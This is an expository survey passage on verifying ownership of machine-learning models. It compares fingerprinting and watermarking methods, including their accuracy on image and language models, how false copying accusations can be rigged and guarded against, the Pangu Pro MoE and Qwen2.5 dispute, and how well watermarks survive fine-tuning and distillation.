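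Shared training data is more likely to mislead the agreement test than the other tests. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. Zhu and colleagues' exact test avoids this problem because its null hypothesis concerns only the starting weights. The training-order test also avoids it if the suspect's developer shuffled the data separately. But if the developer used a public dataset in its published order, the test could flag the suspect model even if the developer never used the reference model's weights.

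The shuffled-neuron test treats a model trained from scratch on the reference model's answers as independent, so it can't be used to prove extraction. Such a copy does depend on the owner's training run, which shaped those answers. But Kuditipudi and colleagues tested fine-tuned and merged models, so their results don't show whether traces of the training order remain detectable in the answers.

If two companies separately fine-tune the same public model, the shuffled-neuron test would correctly find that their models share an origin, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish a common ancestor from direct copying. The training-order test might distinguish them if the owner used only the order of its own fine-tuning data, which the other company never saw. However, fine-tuning sets are often small, so the correlation might be too weak to detect.

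### White-box and black-box methods on language models

*Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026; first posted October 2025) compares methods on LeafBench, a benchmark with 149 versions of seven language models. These include fine-tuned, merged and distilled models, and models with altered instructions. The black-box methods could use at most 200 queries and only the text of the answers.

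| Method | Access to the suspect | AUC | Copies caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | White-box | 0.896 | 63% |
| ZeroPrint | Black-box | 0.720 | 37% |
| TRAP | Black-box | 0.712 | 23% |
| MET | Black-box | 0.661 | 33% |
| LLMmap | Black-box | 0.632 | 25% |
| SEF | Black-box | 0.581 | 28% |

REEF compares the models' internal activations. ZeroPrint, Shao and colleagues' own method, measures how a model's answers change when a few words in the prompt change. They take two unfinished pieces of code, make four variants of each by swapping words for similar ones, and send each of the ten prompts to the model 20 times. They then convert the prompts and answers into lists of numbers and estimate how changes in the prompts affect the answers, which gives a rough, text-based version of a gradient. ModelDiff also compares how models respond to changes in the input.

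ZeroPrint's AUC rose to 0.778 when Shao and colleagues used more variants of each prompt, but even the best black-box method missed most copies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Methods that use the weights directly do much better than REEF. *SELF* (2025) reports that, on 65 models from LeafBench and at the same false-alarm rate, its own method detected 98% of the copies, the older HuRef 89%, and REEF 63%. REEF also detected 63% in Shao and colleagues' tests, so the two sets of results are probably comparable.

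One of the copies that the method in *SELF* missed was a merged model that contained only a small share of TinyLlama's weights. HuRef and REEF missed it too. It is debatable whether using such a small share of another model should count as copying.

Nikolić and colleagues achieved a precision of over 90% under easier conditions than those behind the poor black-box scores, so the results need not conflict. They could send thousands of prompts and see the model's most likely next token each time, without the randomness of ordinary chatbot answers. An owner testing a rival's commercial service could face conditions closer to Shao and colleagues'.

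Black-box results are also less reliable if the provider wants to deceive the tester. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, found that a service can make a weaker model pass as a stronger one in fingerprint checks.

### Models that handle images as well as text

Multimodal models, which take both images and text, are harder to tell apart because developers often build them by connecting an existing language model to a network that processes images, then training the parts to work together. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) applied seven methods designed for language models to 154 versions of 19 multimodal architectures.

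Some white-box methods did well overall. HuRef had an AUC of 0.978 and caught 86% of the modified copies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The three black-box methods had AUCs of 0.56 to 0.77, and the best of them caught only 34%.

Despite their high overall scores, the methods can mislead when two models share a language model. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B come from different developers, but both contain Qwen3-8B. HuRef gave them a similarity of 0.97 out of 1, and all three black-box methods gave them more than 0.95. Huang and colleagues treat such scores as mistakes. The two models do have a common ancestor, but an owner who used the scores to claim that one developer had copied the other's multimodal model would be making a false accusation.

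Huang and colleagues' own white-box method, AttnPrint, measures how strongly a model draws on different parts of an image as it processes each piece of text. Training the language and image parts together shapes this pattern, so it differs even between models that share a language model. AttnPrint gave the same pair a similarity of 0.65 and caught 96% of modified copies overall. REEF gave the pair an even lower similarity of 0.56 but was worse at recognising real copies.

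None of the seven older methods could detect distillation. Huang and colleagues trained 64 models on the answers of larger ones, and the methods' AUCs were all between 0.49 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The students were existing public models, so their weights still mostly reflected their own origins rather than their teachers'.

For these cases, Huang and colleagues propose DistillTrace, another test that gives a p-value. The suspect and several reference models, used as controls, answer the same questions. The tester measures the probability the alleged teacher assigns to each answer. The null hypothesis is that the teacher assigns no higher probabilities to the suspect's answers than to the controls' answers. As with the agreement test, rejecting it shows an unusual similarity, which could also arise if the suspect and teacher shared training data that the controls lacked.

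DistillTrace had an AUC of 0.85 and caught 33% of the distilled models at a 1% false alarm rate. It used 200 questions, and querying the suspect cost about $0.57. The test requires the teacher's token probabilities, which an owner can get from its own model, and questions similar to those the copier used for training. Ordinary changes to how a service runs the suspect weakened the test. When Huang and colleagues varied the randomness of the suspect's answers, the share of distilled models caught fell to 10%.

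## False accusations and how to guard against them

False accusations can be accidental or deliberate. An accidental one occurs when the owner follows the method correctly but an innocent developer's model is closer to the reference model than the threshold allows. In a deliberate one, the accuser prepares evidence that innocent models will match. Better controls and stricter thresholds reduce accidental accusations but do less against deliberate ones, because researchers measure error rates on honestly chosen inputs.

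Some methods wrongly flag many independent models even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran 144 comparisons between image classifiers that they counted as independent. SAC wrongly flagged 39.6% of them, IPGuard 30.6% and ModelDiff 4.0%. Dataset inference, which looks for signs that a suspect model learned from the owner's training data, did worse in tests by Liu and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, independent models scored as high as 90% on its similarity scale, while one copy scored only 72.8%.

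### How an accuser can rig the evidence

In most ownership tests, as Liu and colleagues describe them, the accuser supplies labelled test inputs, and the judge runs the suspect model on them and counts how many of its answers match the labels. If enough match, the judge concludes that the suspect is a copy, assuming that only the reference model and its copies would answer that way. But the judge doesn't check how the accuser found the inputs, and adversarial examples often fool unrelated models too. The accuser can therefore search for inputs that almost any model trained for the task would get wrong in the same way, so a match on those inputs is not evidence of copying.

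The dishonest step can be very small. In the method of Lukas and his co-authors, an honest owner looks for pictures that fool copies but not a set of independent models. A dishonest owner alters each picture until it fools the independent models as well. For attacks that can use any wrong label, Liu and colleagues adjust the pixels to maximise

error of the accuser's model + average error of the independent models

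The experiments used ten independent models for CIFAR-10, eight for a ten-class subset of ImageNet and two for face photographs. Each pixel value could change by up to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, about twice what DeepJudge allows for CIFAR-10. The pictures were still easy to recognise.

Watermarks based on trigger pictures have the same weakness. A dishonest accuser skips the training that embeds the watermark and alters the triggers until ordinary models give the wrong labels. A judge who sees only the answers can't tell this from a real watermark. Liu and colleagues surveyed 11 watermarking schemes and five fingerprinting schemes and found that all 16 rely on a set of test inputs in this way. Their argument doesn't cover watermarks stored in the weights, like that of Uchida and colleagues, but they consider these too easy to remove.

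They then attacked six of the schemes. The table shows how often an innocent suspect gave the accuser's chosen answer. The brackets give the mixed threshold, which averages the scores of independent models and copies, followed by the strict threshold, which is the score of the judge's least similar copy. The accuser's model and the suspect differed in architecture and training data.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Amazon Rekognition |
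|---|---|---|---|
| Adi (watermark) | 94.3% (29.0, 48.0) | 72.6% (23.5, 32.0) | 68.4% (42.4, 59.0) |
| EWE (watermark) | 69.3% (32.9, 64.0) | 87.6% (37.5, 63.0) | 68.0% (2.9, 2.0) |
| Blind watermark | 94.3% (61.5, 100) | 72.6% (65.0, 100) | 68.4% (55.5, 56.0) |
| DAWN (watermark) | 69.3% (38.5, 76.0) | 87.6% (42.5, 82.0) | 68.0% (26.0, 45.0) |
| Lukas (fingerprint) | 94.3% (57.5, 87.0) | 72.6% (30.0, 46.0) | 68.4% (28.5, 36.0) |
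| Dataset inference (fingerprint) | 100% (81.4, 72.8) | 100% (69.6, 62.6) | 99.9% (14.1, 8.2) |

The figures for dataset inference are on its own scale of similarity, not shares of matching answers.

Every false claim succeeded at the mixed threshold. At the strict threshold, Liu and colleagues name only the blind watermark as resisting false claims, which it did on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because its real copies matched every time. In their figures, DAWN is also an exception on CIFAR-10, where its 69.3% is below its strict threshold of 76.0%. That protection disappeared when the suspect shared the accuser's architecture or training photographs.

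Liu and colleagues produced a false claim against Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that detects facial features, without knowing its architecture or training data. They needed only a modest network trained on public photographs of celebrities. When they ran dataset inference on the service honestly, the score was 0.0, compared with 99.9 in the rigged test.

A false accuser's model can be less accurate than the suspect's. On CIFAR-10, an accuser's model with 75.0% accuracy could beat every mixed threshold against a suspect with 86.3%. Making the inputs took about 14 minutes, plus 18 minutes to train each of the ten independent models, and the accuser could then use the same inputs against any number of developers. The accuser does need data similar to the suspect's, so a model trained on rare or private data may be harder to falsely claim as a copy.

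DeepJudge's published results suggest how someone might attack it, although Liu and colleagues did not try this. Tripling the permitted change to each pixel lowered the average RobD of independent CIFAR-10 models to about 0.57. If an accuser used such pictures but quoted the usual threshold of 0.816, most independent models would look like copies on this distance, although the accusation would also require JSD to fall below its own threshold. DeepJudge's procedure should catch this, because the tester measures the controls on the same pictures and their RobD would fall as well. But the accuser could keep the threshold high by using controls trained to resist adversarial examples. A judge should therefore choose the controls, even if the accuser supplies the inputs.

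### Inputs that every model finds easy

ModelDiff, SAC and similar tests compare patterns in the outputs, so a false claim against them doesn't require wrong answers. Shao and colleagues do the reverse of an ordinary attack and change each picture so that the accuser's model makes less error on it:

x′ = x − γ · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here γ sets the size of the change, and the other symbols mean the same as in PGD. The resulting picture is so easy that any competent model gives the right answer with high confidence. Unrelated models then produce nearly the same outputs, so the distance between them shrinks.

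Shao and colleagues tried this on ModelDiff, SAC and Zest. Zest compares which parts of a picture matter most to each model's answer. The table gives average distances from the reference model for classifiers of dog breeds and flowers.

| Method and task | Independent models, honest inputs | Independent models, rigged inputs | Real copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDiff, dogs | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
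| ModelDiff, flowers | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.092 |
| Zest, dogs | 0.177 | 0.114 | 0.095 |
| Zest, flowers | 0.161 | 0.098 | 0.072 |
| SAC, dogs | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| SAC, flowers | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.081 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that all three methods are vulnerable, but the evidence is strong only for ModelDiff, where the attack made innocent models appear closer to the reference model than real copies were. With Zest, the attack closed most of the gap between innocent models and copies. Some false claims might still succeed, because a threshold that catches most copies has to be above their average distance. The attack hardly changed SAC's distances. On dogs, SAC barely separated innocent models from copies even when the inputs had not been manipulated, which is a problem with its accuracy.

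A judge could block this attack by accepting only inputs that the reference model gets wrong. The accuser would then have only the adversarial examples that Liu and colleagues used.

An accuser with access to a model's weights can still produce a false match if the test depends on inputs the accuser chooses. *SELF* compares Llama 2-7B with seven unrelated language models using the activation-based method REEF. The similarity varied widely with the input text and reached 0.68 on one public dataset, so an accuser could report only the most damaging result. HuRef combines the weights with a selection of tokens, and a different selection made Qwen1.5-7B look very similar to Llama 2-7B. *SELF* proposes a method that uses only the weights, so the accuser has no inputs to choose.

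### Registering the evidence before the dispute

A false accusation is much easier to make if the accuser can query the suspect model before preparing the evidence. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) represents the owner's identity as a string of bits, each determined by which of two answers a language model gives to a question. Unless the code is fixed in advance, accusers can look at the model's answers and then decide which answer to each question counts as 0 and which as 1. With twenty questions, they could produce any twenty-bit identity they want. If the code is fixed beforehand, a model that answers at random would match all twenty bits only about once in a million attempts.

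The remedy is for the owner to register a hash of the evidence, a short string that reveals nothing useful about the evidence but would change if the evidence did. A trusted body records the hash with a date. In a dispute, the owner reveals the evidence, and the verifier recomputes the hash, checks that the date is earlier than the suspect model's release, and only then queries that model. The owner registers the hash once and doesn't have to change their own model.

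Requiring accusers to register their test inputs before the suspect model exists also makes rigged inputs easier to catch. As Liu and colleagues explain, an accuser who can query an existing suspect model can make inputs that fool only that model. The judge's independent models would answer those inputs normally, so the evidence would look sound. Rigged inputs registered before the suspect model exists must fool models in general, so they should also fool the judge's models, which would expose the rigging.

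Registration alone does not prevent false claims. All the attacks in the first table work with evidence registered before the suspect model existed. Someone could register inputs that fool most image classifiers and wait for a profitable target. An accuser could also register hundreds of sets and later reveal only the one that matches best. A registry would have to make each claimant disclose every set registered for a model, or charge enough to discourage registering many.

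The bigger practical difficulty is that this system hardly exists. Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a registered timestamp. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that no suitable institution exists, though they think intellectual-property offices or AI regulators could do the job. *iSeal* (2025), a fingerprinting scheme for language models, assumes that both the judge and the registration authority are trustworthy.

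### Letting the judge check or make the inputs

Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models and run the accuser's inputs on them. If the test labels all of these models as copies, the judge should reject the claim. The same kind of control guards against honest error. However, an accuser who files many claims could learn how the judge's models behave and design inputs for which the test clears those models but still flags other independent ones. To prevent this, the judge would need to limit the number of claims or make them expensive.

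Another option is a cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the official procedure for making the inputs. For a fingerprint, this proof would also have to cover the training of the reference model, because an accuser could train that model in a way that produces misleading inputs. Liu and colleagues think such a proof would take far too much computation. For most watermarks it wouldn't work, because the owner chooses the trigger pictures and could pick rigged ones before the proof begins.

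It is simpler for the judge to generate the inputs, and this is more practical with fingerprints than with watermarks. To choose a watermark's triggers, the judge would have to be involved before the owner released each model, even though most models are never disputed. With a fingerprint, the owner registers only the model, and the judge generates the inputs if a dispute arises. DeepJudge would suit this arrangement well because the judge could generate its inputs from the reference model and a set of ordinary examples by a fixed procedure. The judge would still need independent controls in case the accuser had tampered with the reference model.

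Developers can also protect themselves by training their models to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the match on rigged inputs from 94.3% to 32.5%, below most of the mixed thresholds but still above the 29.0% threshold for Adi's watermark. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long. It seems unfair to expect every innocent developer to accept these drawbacks to avoid a false accusation.

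### Signatures chosen in advance

In FIT-Print, the suspect model's outputs must match a pattern that the owner registered beforehand. Shao and colleagues use a 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white drawing of a file and a pen, which gives 256 bits. They convert a model's outputs into bits in two ways.

FIT-ModelDiff takes each bit from a pair of pictures, one ordinary and one slightly altered. The tester calculates the cosine similarity between the model's outputs for the two pictures, and records a 1 if it is at least 0.924 and a 0 otherwise. Before registration, a program adjusts the altered pictures until the reference model's 256 bits reproduce the drawing. It does the same with several copies the owner has made, so that the pattern will survive fine-tuning, pruning and retraining.

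FIT-LIME divides a picture into 256 patches and hides them in random combinations. It measures how uncertain the model's answers become and uses this to estimate a score for how much each patch matters. The sign of each patch's score gives one bit.

A suspect model counts as a copy if at most 31.6% of its bits are wrong, which allows up to 80 wrong bits out of 256. If every bit from an innocent model were a fair coin toss, a match this close would happen about once in a billion tries.

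Both versions identified all 48 copies in the tests, including extracted copies and copies retrained for a new task, and raised no false alarms in 144 comparisons between independent models. The copy with the most errors had 22.7% of its bits wrong. The 144 comparisons reuse the same 48 copies, pairing each with the three reference models it was not made from, so they do not test 144 separate models. In two thirds of them, the copy's original model and the reference model it was compared with had different tasks, one classifying dogs and the other flowers, which should make a false alarm less likely.

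Shao and colleagues then tested what a dishonest accuser could do. They optimised the pictures on independent models as well, to try to make the drawing appear in other innocent models, but the error rates of those models stayed above the threshold. This fits earlier findings that it is harder to make unrelated models give one particular wrong answer than any wrong answer. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a proof, and a better attack might succeed.

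The figure of one in a billion assumes that each bit of an innocent model has a 0.5 probability of matching, and a false accuser tries to raise that probability. If rigged inputs raised it to 0.6, and the bits were otherwise unrelated, an innocent model would be called a copy about once in 400 tries. At 0.7, this would happen about 70% of the time. The assumption can fail even without an attack. When Shao and colleagues used only the suspect's labels, independent models matched about 63% of FIT-ModelDiff's bits on average, although none passed the threshold.

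An accuser could also make every model look like a copy by registering a drawing with at least 176 ones among its 256 bits, along with pairs in which the "altered" picture is practically identical to the original. Any model will give both pictures in a pair nearly the same output, so every bit will be a 1, and enough bits will match the drawing for the model to count as a copy. A registry could prevent this by assigning each owner a random pattern with equal numbers of ones and zeros, and by testing the pictures on independent models before accepting them.

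FIT-Print is non-invasive, but it is less clear whether its signature is an intrinsic fingerprint. With suitable test pictures, an owner could probably make the same network produce a different drawing, so the drawing isn't a property the network already had. The network's response to those tiny changes is intrinsic, and copies inherit it while independent models mostly do not. FIT-Print uses this response to carry a message the owner chose, much as a watermark does, but stores the message in the test pictures instead of the model.

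### Who copied whom

A small distance between two models doesn't show which one was copied, because the distance is the same whichever came first. If company A accuses company B, B can run the same test with its own model as the reference and accuse A. The models might also be similar because both started from the same public model.

Registration helps to establish who had a model first. In the procedure that Liu and colleagues describe, the judge accepts a claim only if the accuser registered before the suspect's developer did. The date proves that the registrant had the model by then, but not that they made it. A thief who registered a stolen model before its owner did would have the earlier date. Owners therefore have to register a model before releasing it or giving partners access to it, and dated training records remain useful in case someone else registers it first.

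In a scheme called proof-of-learning, the owner saves intermediate versions of the model during training, along with the data used between them, so that a judge can repeat the steps. Liu and colleagues find it weak as an ownership test. It works only if the suspect model is identical to the original, so a thief can avoid it with a small change. A thief who uses as much computation as the owner did can also produce a valid record, and later researchers found ways to forge one with less. Such records could still help an accused developer show how it built its own model, which Yiruike failed to do in the Douyin case.

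### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5

A public dispute in July 2025 shows how much an accusation depends on its controls. On 30 June, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters. It is a mixture of experts, meaning it contains many alternative blocks of neurons and uses only some of them for each token. A few days later, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) alleged that Huawei had made the model by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, that is, by converting a model without experts into one with them, instead of training it from scratch.

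Yoon and colleagues compare models by the spread of their weights rather than their individual values. Each layer of a language model contains four tables of attention weights, which control how the model relates one token to others. For each table, they calculate the standard deviation of the weights. This gives four sequences per model, with one number for each layer. They then calculate the correlation between each sequence and the matching sequence from the other model. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

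Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on 5 July, saying it had developed the model independently rather than by further training a competitor's (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The Decoder reports that Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips, and that the analysis had disappeared from GitHub. The accusers also pointed to a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code, according to a TMTPost article by zhangxinyue (2025). Huawei said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. The notice is evidence that Huawei reused code, but a company can use another's code to run a model whose weights it trained itself.

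Two sequences can be highly correlated without sharing any values. Suppose the weights in four successive layers have standard deviations of 0.020, 0.022, 0.024 and 0.026 in one model, and 0.010, 0.013, 0.015 and 0.018 in another. The correlation is 0.997 because both sequences rise steadily. If training tends to make weights more spread out in deeper layers, unrelated models will often have high correlations. A correlation of 0.927 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models reach that level.

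Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models and reported that most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7. But several of these were Qwen models, and correlations within that family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. The researchers also checked models with a known origin, including one that Alibaba had upcycled from an earlier Qwen model, and found closely matching curves. These checks show that descendants can keep the pattern, but not how often models with no common origin share it.

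Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) later supplied many of the missing controls in *Who Built This Model?*. They applied the same measure to 27 pairs of models from different developers, such as Llama 2-7B and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. Five of the 27 scored above 0.927, and the highest reached 0.956. All 20 pairs in which one model was a further-trained version of the other scored between 0.997 and 1.000.

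The two sets of scores may not be comparable, because Chen, Shang and Liu describe theirs as normalised to a range from 0 to 1, while correlations run from −1 to 1. If they shifted and halved each correlation to fit that range, Pangu's 0.927 would be about 0.964 on their scale. That is slightly above all 27 unrelated pairs but well below the real descendants. Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B, which Meta trained separately, scored 0.984, above Pangu's score on either scale. Two models can therefore match more closely than Pangu and Qwen did without one being a copy of the other.

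This evidence does not clear Huawei. Most of the real descendants in the later comparison had received light additional training, whereas Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens. That much training, after a change of architecture, could plausibly lower a real copy's score from 0.99 to 0.93. The correlation justifies further investigation, but it is too weak to support the accusation of fabricated technical reports that Yoon and colleagues also made.

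The case would have been stronger if Yoon and colleagues had compared Pangu with many independently trained models of similar size and depth, including other mixtures of experts. They could also have tested upcycled models with trillions of tokens of further training, to show what score to expect from a copy like the alleged one. They could have fixed the measure and the threshold before looking at Pangu, since one of the 66 pairs of models they searched would always score highest. Both companies published their weights, so anyone could also try the neuron-matching test by Zhu and colleagues, which works across different architectures.

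## Comparison tests and watermarks weighed against each other

The case for comparison tests over watermarks has four premises: a watermark can harm the model, a copier can remove it, it doesn't survive extraction, and a comparison test needs no preparation before the theft. Chen and colleagues rely on all four to argue for DeepJudge. Their experiments support the premises fairly well for the two watermarks they tested, but newer watermarks have weakened the premises about removal and extraction.

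### What a watermark costs

Chen and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 classifier with each kind of watermark. The one with the apple-logo trigger was 82.9% accurate and the one with a 128-bit string in its weights was 83.8% accurate, compared with 84.8% for the unmarked reference model. The 1.0-point gap for the bit string may be chance, because unmarked networks trained on the same photographs from new random weights averaged 84.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The 1.9-point gap for the trigger looks more like a real loss, but one network is too few to be sure.

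*Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (Karim, Feigl and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence, from ten marked and ten unmarked classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. Its watermark, TwinMark, lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points, from 62.6%.

In language models, the loss of performance from watermarking is hard to detect. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DNF*, put four trigger watermarks into Mistral-7B, and its average score on five language tests rose slightly each time, from 33.2% to between 33.8% and 35.6%. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 59.1% to 63.9% over six tests for its own watermark, PROSE. There is no reason to expect a watermark itself to improve a model, but PROSE involves training on another model's worked maths answers, which probably explains why the maths score rose from 56% to 65%. With only about 100 questions per test,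 a loss of a point or two could go unnoticed.

Chen and colleagues also warn that watermarks can create security risks. A trigger is a deliberate fault, and anyone who learns it can use it. It can also go off by accident. Xu and colleagues found that 3 of 10,000 ordinary prompts set off DNF's secret response, and they cite rates of 3% and up to 10% for two older watermarks. A comparison test avoids all these drawbacks, but for many owners a loss of about one point would be reasonable to accept in exchange for better evidence.

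### DeepJudge against two watermarks

In the black-box setting, Chen and colleagues compared the trigger watermark with RobD alone. The watermarked original labelled all cars marked with an apple as "cat". The share labelled "cat" dropped sharply in copies with every layer fine-tuned, copies with a reset last layer, and pruned copies, even those that had lost only 20% of their weights. It was below 1% in extracted copies. RobD still separated the fine-tuned and pruned copies from independent models by a wide margin.

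The white-box results were much closer. The string in the weights identified every fine-tuned and pruned copy, as did NOD and NAD. NAD gave the clearest separation for four of the five kinds of copy, but an owner with access to the weights would have reached the same verdicts with the watermark. Extracted copies lacked the string because the copier trained new weights.

Chen and colleagues then tested copiers who knew about the protection, and wrote that these copiers "completely broke" both watermarks and IPGuard. Their results for the watermarks, shown below, don't support this.

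| Network | Marked cars labelled "cat" | Wrong bits in the weight string |
|---|---|---|
| Marked original | 100% | 3.1% |
| Copy trained to remove that watermark | 0.01% | 46.3% |
| Copy trained to resist adversarial examples | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Copy retrained on house numbers | Not measurable | 6.1% |
| Independent models | 0.03–0.05% | 50.3–50.6% |

Of the three attacks, only training against the particular watermark destroyed the 128-bit string. An average of about 5 bits were wrong after adversarial training, and about 8 after retraining on house numbers. If each bit of an unrelated network has an even chance of matching, the probability of 8 or fewer errors is less than one in a trillion trillion, so the string easily survived both of these attacks.

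Even the trigger watermark may have left a usable trace after adversarial training. An owner who sent such a copy 500 marked images of cars could expect about 27 "cat" answers, compared with fewer than one from an independent model. A low detection threshold could therefore catch many copies, though the rate varied a lot between them and some might escape.

Removing the string lowered the network's accuracy from 83.8% to 71.2%, about as much as when a copier trained against DeepJudge's white-box inputs. Removing the trigger lowered it by only one point. In both cases the copier needed to know the secret. If that secret leaks, the owner can't put a new watermark into a copy someone else already has, but can make new inputs for DeepJudge in minutes. Comparison tests have this advantage even if some watermarks did not fail.

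### Watermarks designed to survive extraction

Chen and colleagues base their third premise on two watermarks that were not designed to survive extraction. They list one that was, the entangled watermark, in a survey of earlier methods, but did not test it against DeepJudge. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the method, uses a very small network to explain why ordinary triggers disappear.

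The network takes two numbers between 0 and 1, x₁ and x₂, and answers "yes" if their sum is more than 1. As a watermark, it also answers "yes" whenever x₂ is −1. A copier who sends only ordinary inputs never sees this second behaviour. The copy in their example learned to answer "yes" when

0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ > 1

and to treat any negative x₂ as zero. This is almost the right rule for ordinary inputs. But when x₂ is −1, the left side can't exceed 0.96, so the copy answers "no" and the watermark is gone.

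Larger networks have the same weakness because they tend to handle triggers with a few neurons that ordinary inputs seldom activate. An entangled watermark makes the network use the same neurons for both. During the part of training that includes marked inputs, the program minimises

classification error − κ × entanglement

Entanglement is high when marked inputs and ordinary inputs from the target class produce similar activations, and κ sets how much weight this similarity gets. When entanglement is high, a copier who learns the ordinary behaviour should also pick up some of the watermark.

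The table shows how often networks gave the secret label to marked inputs, after subtracting the rate for unmarked networks.

| Task | Original with entangled watermark | Extracted copy, ordinary trigger | Extracted copy, entangled watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9% | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| Clothing | 87.8% | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| Clothing, ResNet | 94.2% | 5.7% | 24.6% |
| Spoken words | 96.5% | 3.6% | 41.7% |
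| CIFAR-10 | 25.7% | 7.8% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.9% | 8.3% | 21.6% |

On average, 38% of the entangled watermarks survived extraction, compared with 6% of ordinary ones. Jia and colleagues calculate that an owner could claim a copy with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries. An accusation would need a higher confidence level and more queries. Pruning didn't help the copier much, because lowering the watermark survival rate below 20% also reduced accuracy by more than 40 points on the two tasks the researchers tested.

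The method is weakest on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, even the original network gave the secret label only a quarter of the time, and the copies' rates had a standard deviation of 12 points, so some copies probably carried almost no mark. No threshold worked for this watermark, known as EWE, on Liu and colleagues' face photographs either. Jia and colleagues measured an average accuracy loss of 0.81 points against networks with an ordinary trigger watermark, so the full loss compared with an unmarked network could be higher. For the ResNet trained on clothing, the difference was 3.3 points.

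TwinMark puts its watermark in the outputs that a copier learns from. Some services return class scores, and others return features, which are activations that customers can use in their own software. Karim and colleagues wrote the same secret 64-bit string into both, then trained ten copies on the scores and ten on the features. They detected the mark in all twenty, with an average of 11.1% of the bits wrong in the copies trained on scores and 3.4% in those trained on features. CosWM, an older watermark also designed to survive this kind of copying, appeared in none of its twenty copies.

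Each TwinMark copy carried the mark only in the kind of output it had imitated. The method needs the full scores or features, and Karim and colleagues have not tested whether it protects a service that returns only labels. An operator can also hide the feature mark completely by rotating the features, which mixes the numbers together without changing the class scores.

Four of five standard removal methods erased the score mark from all ten copies, but lowered their accuracy from 59% to between 40% and 47%. Copies of unmarked networks lost just as much accuracy, so the removal methods caused the loss. A gentler method might erase the mark while reducing accuracy less.

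A watermark that failed only against extraction would still be useful if extracting a model usually took much longer than training one. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that extracting a traffic-sign classifier took about 9.5 times as long as training one. This older argument is much weaker for language models, because a copier can start with a free public model and train it on a competitor's answers.

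### Language-model watermarks after fine-tuning and distillation

Sun and colleagues' PROSE hides a watermark in how a model phrases its conclusions. The owner chooses a field, such as maths, and a secret set of sentence structures that link a calculation to its result. Another model writes answers that follow these structures, and the owner fine-tunes the protected model on an equal mix of those answers and ordinary ones. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it 100 new maths questions and counts the answers that end with one of the secret structures.

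PROSE is a watermark in the sense used here because the owner has to alter the model, though Sun and colleagues call it a fingerprint. They compared it with five other methods. The fine-tuned copies in the table below come from one model and four sets of training data. The pruned copies, which had half their weights removed, come from three models and two pruning methods.

| Watermark | Secret behaviour | Fine-tuned copies caught | Pruned copies caught | Distilled copies caught |
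|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Fixed reply to 8 prompts | 3 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Scalable Fingerprinting | Unlikely replies to 1,024 prompts | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Chain & Hash | Replies to 10 prompts, chosen by a cryptographic hash | 2 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| CTCC | Reply set off by contrasts between turns of a conversation | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| SCW | Preference for certain tokens in maths answers | 1 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
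| PROSE | Sentence structures in maths answers | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Each distilled copy learned from 1,000 of the marked model's answers, 5% to 80% of which were to maths questions. When 5%, or 50 answers, were to maths questions, 57 of the copy's 100 test answers followed a secret structure. Without any maths answers, PROSE failed too. A copier who wants a model for another purpose could therefore avoid the mark without knowing it exists.

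The older watermarks did not survive distillation, which supports Chen and colleagues' third premise. PROSE is a clear exception, but the evidence comes from its own developers, who tested distillation on only one model, with about three billion weights. They also assumed that the copier doesn't know the secret structures.

Watermarks varied in how well they survived fine-tuning in other tests as well. After Xu and colleagues fine-tuned marked versions of Mistral-7B on two further datasets, Instructional Fingerprinting still worked every time, while another method, HashChain, never did. Their own method, DNF, hides its trigger in the style and wording of a prompt. It worked between 34% and 98% of the time, depending on the style and the dataset.

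Instructional Fingerprinting, the watermark that lasted best in those tests, was also the easiest to notice, because it uses odd text that a service could filter out before it reaches the model. DNF's triggers look more natural, but merging can weaken them. When the marked model made up half of the merged model, DNF's Shakespearean trigger still worked at least 97% of the time. When it made up 30%, the trigger worked 59% of the time with one merging method and never with the other.

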